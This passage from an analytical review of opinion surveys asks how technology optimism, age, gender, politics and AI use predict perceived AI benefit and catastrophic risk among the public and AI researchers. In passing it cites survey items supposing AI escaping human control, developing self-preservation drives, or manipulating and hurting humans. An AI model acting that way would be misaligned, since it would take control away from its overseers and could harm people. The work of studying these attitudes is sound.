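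When age, gender and readiness for AI in particular were held constant, technology readiness was still linked to more perceived benefit (a standardised coefficient of 0.11) but had no significant link with perceived risk (0.06, towards *more* risk). Here too, the adjustment may remove part of the link. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes technology readiness and familiarity with AI as the strongest individual predictors of positive attitudes. However, age was more closely linked to perceived risk (0.20) than either of them.

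#### Do people who expect more from AI fear it more?

The survey also provides a rough test of whether belief in AI's power raises worry. People who thought more of the 71 developments would happen saw AI as both riskier (correlation 0.21) and more beneficial (0.14). A general good or bad feeling about AI can't easily explain this, because it would push risk and benefit in opposite directions. Among people who saw the same amount of benefit, the correlation between expectation and perceived risk rises to about 0.40.

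This partly supports the idea that worry depends on separate beliefs. But the 71 statements range from AI being humorous to AI deciding about our deaths, so expecting more of them to come true is not the same as expecting powerful AI. Many also describe harms, and people who expect more harm will naturally see more risk.

Technology readiness did not correlate significantly with these expectations, and given the sample size, any correlation was probably below about 0.1. Technology-ready people did not expect noticeably more from AI than others did, so their expectations could hardly have made them more worried. This may not hold for technology optimists, or for expectations about superhuman AI.

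#### Why the data can't settle the comparison

The published correlations use each person's average rating of 15 randomly chosen statements, which combines loss of control with job losses, surveillance and robot companions for the elderly. A technology-ready person could therefore have a below-average risk score because they rate everyday harms as much less risky than other people do, even if they rate the destruction of humanity the same as everyone else.

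Brauner and colleagues made their data public, so other researchers could calculate each statement's correlation with readiness. But each person rated only a random selection of statements, so few people rated both statements in any pair. About 230 people rated any one statement, enough to estimate its correlation with readiness to within about 0.13. Only about 46 rated any particular pair, such as "destroys many jobs" and "destroys humanity". If their answers to the two correlated at 0.5, the margin of error on the difference between the two statements' correlations with readiness would be about ±0.29, larger than any difference we could reasonably expect.

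A better approach would be to group the statements, for example with loss of control, the destruction of humanity and AI seeing humans as a threat in one set and everyday harms in another. More people would then have rated at least one statement from each set. But the sets would differ in reliability, because most people would have rated only one statement about catastrophe, or none.

When respondents had to choose one priority for governing AI, 45% picked human control and supervision, compared with 13% for transparency. Their reasons may range from concern about an AI takeover to wanting a doctor to check an AI's diagnosis.

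### People who see both benefit and danger

Even in Germany, where perceived risk and benefit had a strong negative correlation (−0.64), many people saw a lot of both. If the two follow a bell-shaped distribution, about 28% of the people who saw above-median benefit also saw above-median risk.

Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022), in *Whose AI?*, looked for such people in a nationally representative survey of 2,700 Americans. They used latent class analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers instead of placing everyone on a line from positive to negative. They found five groups:

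- The negative see more risk than benefit.
- The ambivalent see high risks and high benefits.
- The tepid see slightly more benefit than risk.
- The ambiguous see moderate risks and moderate benefits.
- The indifferent see little of either.

Ambivalent and indifferent people might give the same answer when asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, although ambivalent people see far more danger.

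The groups also suggest how technology optimism could be linked to acceptance of AI but not to worry about it. If optimists are less likely than skeptics to be in the negative group and more likely to be in the ambivalent one, they would see more benefit in AI and support it more, but they might not see less risk. Bao and colleagues formed the groups from opinions of AI, not of technology in general, so the groups alone can't show where optimists belong. They published the study before ChatGPT came out, and the groups have probably changed since.

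A newer project in California grouped people partly by which dangers they had in mind. Researchers from four organisations conducted a statewide survey, focus groups and interviews in May and June 2025. *Mapping California’s AI Tribes, From Optimists to Alarmed Populists* (Stone, 2025) describes the five groups they found.

| Group | Share | View of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 14% | Enthusiastic, and wary of government oversight |
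| Hopeful Regulators | 23% | Enthusiastic, but want enforceable rules |
| Pragmatic Skeptics | 14% | Worried about jobs, inequality and privacy, but open to persuasion |
| Alarmed Populists | 19% | See AI as a threatening force that can act on its own |
| Cautiously Disengaged | 30% | Critical of AI, but see it as having little to do with their lives |

More than half of the 37% in the two enthusiastic groups are Hopeful Regulators, who are optimistic about innovation but think the government has to prevent misuse. People can be enthusiastic about AI and still see dangers in it, although the dangers Stone mentions for this group are not catastrophic.

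The Pragmatic Skeptics and the Alarmed Populists are more informative about catastrophe. Both dislike where AI is heading, but in Stone's description only the Alarmed Populists tend to imagine it acting on its own, often using metaphors from science fiction. They are also anxious about losing jobs, so their everyday and catastrophic worries go together, as we would expect if both came from a general bad feeling about technology. The Pragmatic Skeptics seem to have everyday worries without much fear of an AI takeover.

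This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Stone, who runs one of the four organisations, gives no sample size or measure of technology optimism, and the descriptions rely partly on focus groups. Sorting methods like this one can also divide people into neat groups when the differences between them are gradual. But if many techno-skeptics resemble the Pragmatic Skeptics, technology optimism will predict worry about jobs and privacy better than it predicts worry about catastrophe.

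## How technology optimism compares with other predictors

Technology optimism predicts approval of AI well. In the World Values Survey, it was a better predictor of who calls AI good for humanity than any of nearly 300 other variables, including gender, education and religion. Other characteristics are often better predictors of how dangerous people think AI is, and on the question of AI ending humanity, the largest recent difference is between political groups.

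### Expecting benefits from AI

The most useful comparison comes from a single survey, which avoids differences in wording and timing. In October 2025, researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison surveyed 2,519 US adults. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) divides the respondents into three groups by their regard for science. This measure combines trust in science as a source of knowledge, willingness to let scientists take part in public decisions, and confidence that science and technology benefit society. Only the last of these is technology optimism, so the measure is a rough substitute for it.

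Among people with high regard for science, 37% expected AI to be highly beneficial for society (the top two answers on a five-point scale), compared with 18% among those with low regard. That 19-point gap is much larger than the gaps between men and women (30% and 22%), college graduates and people with a high school education or less (28% and 21%), and Republicans and Democrats (29% and 27%).

The gap was even larger for federal funding of AI research, which 62% of people with high regard for science supported, compared with 32% of those with low regard. But this is partly because the two measures overlap, since someone who defers to scientists will probably want the government to fund research on almost anything.

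People aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to expect large benefits (31%), compared with 24% of the youngest adults and 20% of people aged 65 and over. A regression that assumes a straight-line relationship with age could miss much of this pattern.

How often people use AI is another strong predictor of approval. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) covers a probability-based panel of 1,320 US adults surveyed in June and July 2026. Among those who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to have a positive impact on the country over ten years, compared with 9% of those who had not used it at all. People who like AI presumably use it more, so we can't conclude that using it makes them like it.

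Researchers who control for AI use when studying politics could get different results depending on whether they ask about trying AI or using it regularly. In March 2026, YouGov found that 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61% of very conservative ones, but 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative.

In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults about AI chatbots in December 2025 and found that men were consistently more positive than women. Overall, 77% of respondents felt enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. The sample came from Prolific, and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC. These respondents were therefore probably more comfortable with technology than the British public.

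### Perceiving risk and everyday harms

In the Wisconsin survey, regard for science predicted perceived benefit much better than perceived risk. Among people with high regard for science, 48% saw AI as highly risky for society, compared with 53% of people with low regard. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between these two groups would be about ±5 points, so there may be no difference. The middle group was the least worried, at 44%. This resembles the German finding that technology readiness predicts the perceived benefits of AI better than its perceived dangers.

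Education had almost no relationship with seeing high risk. College graduates expected more benefit than people with a high school education or less, but 48% of both groups saw high risk. Party also made very little difference, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans seeing high risk. Women were somewhat more likely than men to see high risk (51% and 45%).

The largest gap was between age groups. Among people aged 18 to 25, 57% saw high risk, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over. Earlier research often found the opposite. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* cites a 2024 finding that younger Americans were more likely to trust AI, and older Germans perceived more risk than younger ones. Young Americans have grown warier since then, and their excitement has also dropped, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026). Age could therefore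 have ranked high as a predictor in both an old study and a new one, but with the effect reversed.

These gaps are not adjusted for one another. Young adults differ from older ones in politics, education and use of AI, which could explain some of the gap between them.

#### Sixteen concerns and twelve predictors

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, asked 403 US adults how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, including misinformation, job losses, superintelligence and people ceding more and more control to AI. In *Study Report*, Travis M. averages each person's answers and tries to predict that average with one model, using age, gender, education, knowledge of AI, class, income, urban or rural location, religiosity, spirituality and three measures of conservatism.

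Together, these predictors explained 8% of the variation in concern. Among 403 people, 12 useless predictors would explain about 3% by chance, so the true figure is probably nearer 5%. Only two predictors had statistically significant, non-negligible links to concern. Concern was higher among women than men (a coefficient of 0.25) and rose with spirituality (0.12).

Gender and spirituality are about equally useful predictors here, since their p-values imply partial correlations of about 0.13 and 0.15. Gender's coefficient is about twice as large, but the coefficients aren't comparable, because being a woman is a yes-or-no variable and spirituality varies by degrees. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, optimism about science had a partial correlation of about −0.16 with concern about mostly everyday outcomes. Optimism therefore seems to predict these worries about as well as gender does,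 though the two studies adjusted for different things.

Politics was not significant in the model, but general, social and fiscal conservatism overlap heavily, so each can look unimportant when all three are in a regression, even if politics matters. Separate correlations are more informative. More conservative people were less concerned about inequality (−0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). Correlations with the other 14 concerns were no stronger than 0.15 in either direction.

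People who worried about one of the 16 problems tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between concerns was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers, as we would expect if worry partly reflects a general feeling about AI. But that leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so a predictor could still be related quite differently to worry about scams and worry about superintelligence.

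#### Heavy users and the intensity of worry

In the Annenberg survey, AI use was almost unrelated to opinions about some everyday harms. Heavy users and non-users were about equally likely to expect AI to have a negative effect on jobs (57% and 58%) and on privacy (69% and 68%).

However, only 26% of heavy users expected a *very* negative effect on jobs, compared with 41% of non-users. Non-users were also more likely to be unsure (14%, compared with 5%). Reducing the answers to "negative" and "not negative" would hide almost all of the modest link with use that appears on the full scale. The same could happen with technology optimism if optimists expect the same problems as skeptics but think they will be milder.

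### Worrying about catastrophe

Few surveys let us compare predictors of worry about catastrophe, and some of the available questions are only loosely related to AI. In 2026, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were that a technology would cause the end of the human race. Overall, 41% were concerned and 45% were not, compared with 43% and 51% among people who had ever worked in the technology industry. Excluding people who gave no opinion, 48% of all respondents and 46% of the industry group were concerned.

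People who have worked in technology probably like it more than most people do, so this is mild evidence against a strong link between liking technology and worrying less about extinction. The evidence is only mild because some of them will have left the industry disillusioned, and because the question covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses as well as AI.

#### Use of AI

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024 about AI that has experiences, such as pleasure and pain. Of these adults, 59% agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experiences, and 14% disagreed. In a model that also included age, gender, religiosity and political orientation, people who used generative AI more often were less likely to agree.

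The statement compares two kinds of AI. Someone who expects every advanced AI to kill us could disagree with it, because experiences would make no difference. The result therefore doesn't show that frequent users are less worried about extinction.

This result could also be due to chance. Each respondent rated a random half of 14 statements about governance, risks and benefits, and only 355 people gave a usable answer to this one. Five predictors and 14 statements gave 70 possible links, and three or four of those would look significant by chance alone. The researchers did not correct for this and describe the analysis as exploratory. The result does fit frequent users' other answers, since they also opposed banning such systems and were more likely to expect them to behave morally.

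*Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports that 11% of people concerned about a loss of human agency frequently used generative AI, the same share as among people concerned about job losses. Low use therefore doesn't distinguish people with an everyday worry about jobs from people with a worry closer to loss of control. Among people concerned about AI's effect on the climate, 21% were frequent users. Men and women concerned about human agency used AI about equally often, but among people concerned about mental health, 24% of men and 12% of women were frequent users.

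#### Trust, religion and personality

Institutional trust plausibly predicts worry, since people who expect companies and governments to handle AI competently have less to fear. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures trust in AI separately from trust in the institutions meant to control it, using a nationally representative sample of 1,099 US adults from 2023. But it uses trust and perceived risk to predict support for slowing or banning AI development, not worry about catastrophe.

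National percentages can't show whether people who distrust AI leaders are more worried about AI. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Given these totals, the share who were both distrustful and concerned could be anywhere from 47% to 73%. It would be about 54% if the two attitudes were unrelated. Only 3% had a lot of trust, so a survey would need to be very large to measure concern in that group reliably.

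Religion has no simple link with worry about AI. In the Clearer Thinking data, spirituality correlated at 0.25 with concern about autonomous weapons, the strongest correlation the study reports between it and any single concern. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* lists no link between concern about ceding control to AI and any demographic characteristic. In the 2024 survey about AI that has experiences, people who were more religious were more supportive of banning it, but this may reflect an objection to creating minds rather than fear of them.

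Evidence on personality is even more limited. Guingrich and Graziano's summary gives no effect sizes for neuroticism or loneliness, so we can't tell whether they are stronger or weaker predictors than optimism.

### Politics, a predictor that changed

Research before 2023 usually linked conservatism to wariness about AI. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, asked 400 online workers how risky it is to rely on AI. After controlling for age, gender, income and education, social conservatism predicted perceived risk with standardised coefficients of 0.14 for medical diagnosis and 0.22 for driverless cars. For AI in general, the coefficient was 0.08 and not statistically significant.

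The last of the three questions is the most relevant to catastrophe, because respondents had just read that AI might develop its own goals and "manipulate or hurt humans". But they had also read about unemployment, and the phrase "relying on AI" suggests everyday use. In the same models, gender was a more consistent predictor than conservatism. Converted to partial correlations, the associations with being a woman were 0.20 for medical diagnosis, 0.18 for driverless cars and 0.14 for AI in general.

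By 2026, liberals in the United States were more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity. In the YouGov polls described earlier, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% in three years, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 44%. If each poll included about 300 liberals, the margin of error on the 19-point rise would be about ±8 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

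Other surveys suggest the change was recent, though their questions differ. The Wisconsin survey found almost no party gap in perceived risk in October 2025. In the summer of 2026, 66% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans in the Annenberg panel expected AI to be bad for jobs. That September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans described AI's risks as very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The strong wording of "very serious" may explain some of the increase in the party gap.

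The Clearer Thinking study doesn't show whether liberals and conservatives already differed on catastrophe in October 2025, because it listed only correlations above 0.15, and a gap as large as YouGov's 17 points could produce a smaller one. When two groups are the same size and about half of people give an answer, the correlation is roughly the gap in percentage points divided by 100, so YouGov's gap corresponds to about 0.17 among liberals and conservatives. If a third of the public is moderate and has intermediate views, the correlation across everyone is about 0.14.

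#### What this means for older rankings

In 2023, ideology would have ranked near the bottom among predictors of worry about extinction. In 2026, its correlation with that worry is about 0.14, which in size is near the top of the range estimated earlier for technology optimism (−0.03 to −0.17, depending on the study). Ideology may now be the better predictor of the two, but researchers have measured its link to worry directly, while the estimates for optimism rest on the assumption that optimism is related to worry only through people's opinion of AI.

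Averaging old and new studies can also be misleading because of the reversal. If conservatives were more worried in one study and liberals in the next, the average difference between them would be close to zero, even though the two groups differed in both periods.

The political change probably would not have altered the link between technology optimism and worry by much. Suppose that liberals are somewhat more optimistic about technology, with a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure). If the correlation between liberalism and worry rose from −0.03 to 0.14 and nothing else changed, the correlation between optimism and worry would rise by 0.2 × 0.17, or about 0.03. That could erase a weak negative correlation, but not a moderate one.

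The direct link between optimism and worry may have changed too. Someone who based their optimism on smartphones and vaccines in 2023 has since had three years of news about much more capable AI. Researchers would have to ask the same questions about technology and catastrophe again to find out. Older findings about gender may be more likely to still hold, because women were more worried than men in Castelo and Ward's data and the surveys from 2025. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, also concludes from earlier research that women are consistently more anxious about AI.

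### The published effects side by side

The table gives partial correlations where the published figures allow a reasonable conversion, and percentage-point differences otherwise. "Regard for science" is the Wisconsin measure that includes technology optimism.

| Source and sample | Outcome | Metric | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders and Nungsari, 24 countries, from 2024 | AI is good for humanity | Approximate standardised coefficient | Technology optimism: 0.10 to 0.33 where the link was clear |
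| Eom and colleagues, 2,519 US adults, 2025 | AI is highly beneficial for society | Gap in points, unadjusted | High v low regard for science: +19; men v women: +8; college v high school or less: +7; Republicans v Democrats: +2 |
| Eom and colleagues, same survey | AI is highly risky for society | Gap in points, unadjusted | Ages 18–25 v 65+: +13; women v men: +6; high v low regard for science: −4.5; Democrats v Republicans: +2; college v high school or less: 0 |
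| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 1,320 US adults, 2026 | AI's impact on the US is positive; its impact on jobs is negative | Gap in points, unadjusted | Heavy users v non-users: +20 for the US; −1 for jobs |
| *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, 1,330 US adults, 2024 | Concern about eight mostly everyday outcomes | Partial correlation | Optimism about science: −0.16 |
| Travis M., 403 US adults, 2025 | Average of 16 concerns | Partial correlation | Spirituality: 0.15; women: 0.13 |
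| Castelo and Ward, 400 online workers, published 2021 | Risk of AI in diagnosis; in driverless cars; in general | Partial correlation | Women: 0.20; 0.18; 0.14. Conservatism: 0.14; 0.22; 0.08 (not significant) |
| YouGov, US, 2023 and 2026 | Concern about AI ending humanity | Gap in points, unadjusted | Liberals v conservatives: −3 in 2023; +17 in 2026 |
| YouGov, US, 2026 | Concern about any technology ending humanity | Gap in points, unadjusted | Democrats v Republicans: +9 |
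| Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 825 US adults, 2024 | AI with experiences is more dangerous than AI without | Direction only | More use of generative AI: less agreement |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows, but they can still be unfair. Comparing only the youngest and oldest adults makes age look like a stronger predictor relative to gender, because it leaves out everyone in the middle, whereas the gap between men and women includes almost everyone.

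Measurement error can make optimism look like a weaker predictor of worry than age or gender even when it isn't. People report their age and gender almost perfectly, but their answers to attitude questions vary from one day to the next. In the Annenberg panel, the same people's expectations of AI's impact on the country correlated at only 0.64 between the two waves, about four months apart. Some of them had changed their minds, and the rest of the variation was noise. Such noise weakens optimism's correlation with worry but barely affects the correlations for age and gender.

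### How adjustment can hide a link

Holding constant a variable that is part of the reason a predictor matters is known as over-adjustment.

Castelo and Ward's results show how large the effect can be. More conservative people were less comfortable relying on driverless cars, with a standardised coefficient of −0.20. They also saw more risk in them (0.21), and people who saw more risk were less comfortable (−0.76). The part of the link that runs through perceived risk is therefore

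0.21 × (−0.76) ≈ −0.16,

which leaves −0.20 + 0.16 = −0.04 when perceived risk is held constant. (The article prints 0.03, which may be missing a minus sign.) For medical diagnosis, the coefficient fell from −0.12 to −0.04.

Conservatives were less comfortable with driverless cars than liberals were, apparently because they thought the cars were riskier. The adjusted coefficients alone could suggest that the two groups were equally comfortable.

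Technology optimism has the same problem with perceived benefit and with trust. Suppose optimism correlates at −0.20 with worry about catastrophe, while trust in AI developers correlates at 0.40 with optimism and at −0.40 with worry. In a regression with both predictors, the coefficient for optimism is

(−0.20 − 0.40 × (−0.40)) / (1 − 0.40²) ≈ −0.05,

while the coefficient for trust is about −0.38. Optimism now looks nearly irrelevant.

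Whether −0.20 or −0.05 better measures optimism's effect on worry depends on the role of trust. If good experiences with technology lead people to trust the companies that build AI, and this trust makes them worry less, then controlling for trust removes part of optimism's real effect, and −0.20 is the better figure. But some people may trust institutions in general, which makes them both optimistic about technology and less worried about AI. In that case, −0.05 is closer to optimism's own effect. Both are probably true to some extent, and a survey taken at one time can't separate them.

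The choice of controls can also distort a ranking of predictors. Controlling for optimism can remove part of the link between age and worry if young people worry more because they have become disillusioned with technology. Controlling for age doesn't remove any of optimism's effect in this way, because people's views on technology don't change their age. *Will AI Take My Job?* raises a similar possibility, that digital literacy and confidence account for age differences in fear of AI. A model that includes all of these factors may make age look unimportant even when young and old people have very different worries.

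Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting the model in steps. They could start with optimism, age, gender and education, then add general institutional trust, and finally trust in AI companies and perceived benefits of AI. If the coefficient for optimism stayed near −0.20 until the last step and then shrank to −0.05, the link between optimism and worry would probably run through opinions of AI. If it shrank as soon as general trust was added, a common cause would be more likely.

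## Surveys of AI researchers and technically trained students

AI researchers tend to expect more good from AI than the public does, so their answers can show whether people with high hopes for a technology also fear that it will cause a catastrophe. The test is limited because neither expertise nor a job in AI measures technology optimism. Someone may study AI for the salary, for the mathematics, or out of concern that it could cause human extinction. Technical training is associated with optimism in some groups, such as the Georgia Tech students who were less techno-skeptical than the US public. But none of the results below directly links technology optimism to an answer about catastrophe.

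The results also depend on who answers. There is no complete list of AI experts to sample at random, so survey teams usually email people who have published papers, and most of them don't reply. Those who do may have unusually strong feelings about AI, in either direction.

### More hopeful than the public

In 2024 Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based experts drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. It also reports that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

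Pew did not weight the experts' answers, so the results depend on who replied. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect from AI. The overall figure was 56%, which implies that about a quarter of the experts were women. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's.

Neither question mentions catastrophe, but Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked about it in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. They gave 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and the German public the same 71 statements about the next ten years. On average, the experts saw less risk in these developments (+19%, compared with +35% among the public) and more benefit (+15%, compared with −5%). They also thought it less likely that AI would escape human control or destroy humanity.

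The result for those two statements is uncertain. Each expert rated only 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement got about 25 ratings, with a margin of error of 20 points or more on a scale from −100 to +100. Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts and emails to authors, and asked recipients to pass the invitation on. More than half of the experts described themselves as "well-informed" or as having basic knowledge, not as experts. The expert sample was also much younger than the public sample, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51. Since older people in the public sample saw more risk, age may explain some of the gap. The answers are also old; Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, dates them to early 2023.

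Even a reliable gap would not show that experts dismiss catastrophe. The scale ran from "will not happen" to "will happen", and someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity would probably choose an answer near "will not happen". Someone who expects the disaster in 20 years would probably do the same, because the statements covered only ten years.

A high opinion of AI's benefits was a weaker sign of low perceived risk among the experts than among the public. Perceived risk and benefit correlated at −0.30 among the experts, compared with −0.64 among the public. By the same calculation that gave 28% for the public, about 40% of the experts who saw above-median benefit also saw above-median risk (95% interval 35% to 46%). Part of this difference may arise because experts vary less in their general feelings about AI, which would weaken the correlation. The ratings also combine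 all 71 topics, most of which have nothing to do with catastrophe.

### Extremely good and extremely bad outcomes

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey to ask AI researchers for the probability of catastrophe. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 responded. They imagined that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" (such as rapid growth in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (such as human extinction).

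Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremely good outcomes and extremely bad ones, such as human extinction. While 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of these net optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. This group made up about a third of all respondents.

Net optimists were less likely than other respondents to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Across the whole sample, 58% did so, which implies a share of about 78% among people who were not net optimists. If both answers are treated as yes-or-no variables, the correlation between being a net optimist and giving at least a 5% chance is about −0.28.

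Some of that correlation arises because respondents divided the same 100% between good and bad outcomes, so every point they gave to one was a point they couldn't give to the other. The correlation is also with optimism about AI, and the link with optimism about technology in general is probably weaker. But it shows that people could be optimistic about advanced AI and still have considerable fear of extinction, even when the same question measured both.

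#### Three ways to ask about extinction

Each respondent also received, at random, one of three more direct questions asking for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
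| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The often-quoted range of 38% to 51% comes from these figures and the earlier question, in which 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance.

Of the two questions without a deadline, the second had a mean 3.2 points higher, with a margin of error of about ±2.3. It should have been lower, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. Describing how the catastrophe would happen seems to have made it more believable. If a survey asked optimists one version and skeptics the other, the wording alone could produce a difference between the groups.

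Other groups have given much lower numbers. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100. The study's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 0.38%.

#### Did worried researchers answer more often?

About 15% of the authors who received an invitation took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that this may have biased the results towards alarm. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this by offering $50 and describing the topic only as the future of AI progress.

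AI Impacts, which ran the survey, could check whether people already worried about AI had skewed the results, because it had asked respondents how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Its *FAQ* reports that people who had thought about this only a little, or hardly at all, gave a median extinction probability of 5%, the same as everyone else. These people are unlikely to have responded because of a long-standing fear of AI, so campaigners can't account for the median. We still don't know what the 85% who didn't respond would have said.

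These figures are now old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon". The 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, still relied on Pew's comparison, according to *When experts and the public see AI differently* (Rossi, 2026). Between 2023 and 2026, American liberals became much more worried about AI ending humanity, and researchers' views may have changed too.

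### A tool or an agent

People with similar training disagree a lot about AI catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) got responses to nine statements from 111 AI experts, about 10% of those he emailed. Most respondents were academics, and about 9% were AI safety researchers.

Of these experts, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least 20% agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible because someone can think that others exaggerate a risk and still want researchers to take it seriously. The 77% therefore doesn't measure how many think catastrophe is likely. The few safety researchers in the sample don't explain the high figure, because academics and industry staff also agreed on average (3.95 and 3.71 on a five-point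 scale).

Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts saw future AI as a tool without goals of its own, which people could turn off if it misbehaved. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives such as self-preservation. Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, and experts with the first view tended to want it sooner. Those who wanted AGI soon leaned towards agreeing that we can always turn AI off (an average of 3.4), while those who never wanted it disagreed (1.8).

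Wanting AGI soon is a kind of optimism about AI, and in Field's survey it went with less concern. But beliefs about control could explain most of that link, because people who are sure the off switch will work have little reason to delay AGI, while others may want to wait even if they love technology. Field had too few respondents to separate the effect of optimism from that of beliefs about control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. The cause is unclear here too, since reading about the dangers may make people worry, and worried people may read more about them.

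#### Students who had taken an AI class

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) analysed responses from 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in April 2024, of whom 98 had taken a computer science class on AI. About 40% of all the students agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Students who had taken an AI class were more likely to agree (p = 0.005), but that p-value corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17 to 0.23, depending on how the researchers grouped the answers.

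Students who had taken an AI class also expected AI to surpass humans sooner. About half of them thought it would be more capable than humans in almost all regards within 30 years. This fits the idea that people who expect more powerful AI worry more about catastrophe, and it counts against the idea that technical knowledge makes the worry go away.

But some students may have taken a class because they already worried about AI, and the involvement of a campus AI safety group in running the survey may have attracted others like them. Responses to the statement also measure how high a priority students think the risk should be, not how likely they think it is.

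### Naming one worry

The Harvard students also described their biggest concerns in their own words. Hirabayashi and colleagues sorted the answers into categories. Only 9 of the 134 entries were about extinction, compared with 44 about job loss, yet 40% of the sample thought extinction risk should be a global priority.

The same kind of gap appears among researchers. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,718 answers. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control (whether AI follows human values and stays under human control) for 4.0%. Together with answers about disempowerment, advanced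 AI and unspecified safety fears, these make up at most 12%.

O'Donovan and colleagues may be right to conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a normal technology, but the 3.4% is weak evidence about how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might name misinformation instead, because they are certain that AI is already spreading it. A second researcher who gives extinction only a 1% chance might still name it, because nothing else would be as bad. Only the second counts towards the 3.4%, although the first thinks extinction is ten times as likely.

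Asking researchers only for their top worry also hides their other worries. If every researcher's second-greatest fear were extinction, the survey would record nobody as fearing it. Grace and colleagues avoided this by having respondents rate 11 scenarios separately. For each scenario, including a powerful AI with badly set goals causing a catastrophe, more than 30% thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. False information still ranked first, at 86%. Researchers can therefore rank everyday harms highest, as O'Donovan and colleagues found, while many also take catastrophe seriously.

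The two teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats AI researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a much lower response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues put the rate at 7.6%, counting everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 people they analysed were about 4% of those they invited. Neither survey can be assumed to represent the whole field.

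About half of the researchers in the London survey thought that AGI is inevitable. They were much more likely than those who disagreed to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their top worry, though few did (5%, compared with 1%). We don't know whether the same people gave both answers, but the pattern is what we would expect if believing in powerful AI raises both hopes and fears.

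More direct evidence comes from a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise. It used much the same groups as the earlier study of the US public. About 41% of the scientists were ambivalent, seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive. Scientists were more enthusiastic than the public, but most of the enthusiasts also saw high risks. For many, those risks may have been job losses or misinformation rather than extinction.

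## Experiments and repeated polls

Technology optimism could lower worry about AI, worry about AI could make people less optimistic about technology, or a third trait such as anxiety could affect both. A one-time survey can't distinguish between these explanations because all three predict the same correlation.

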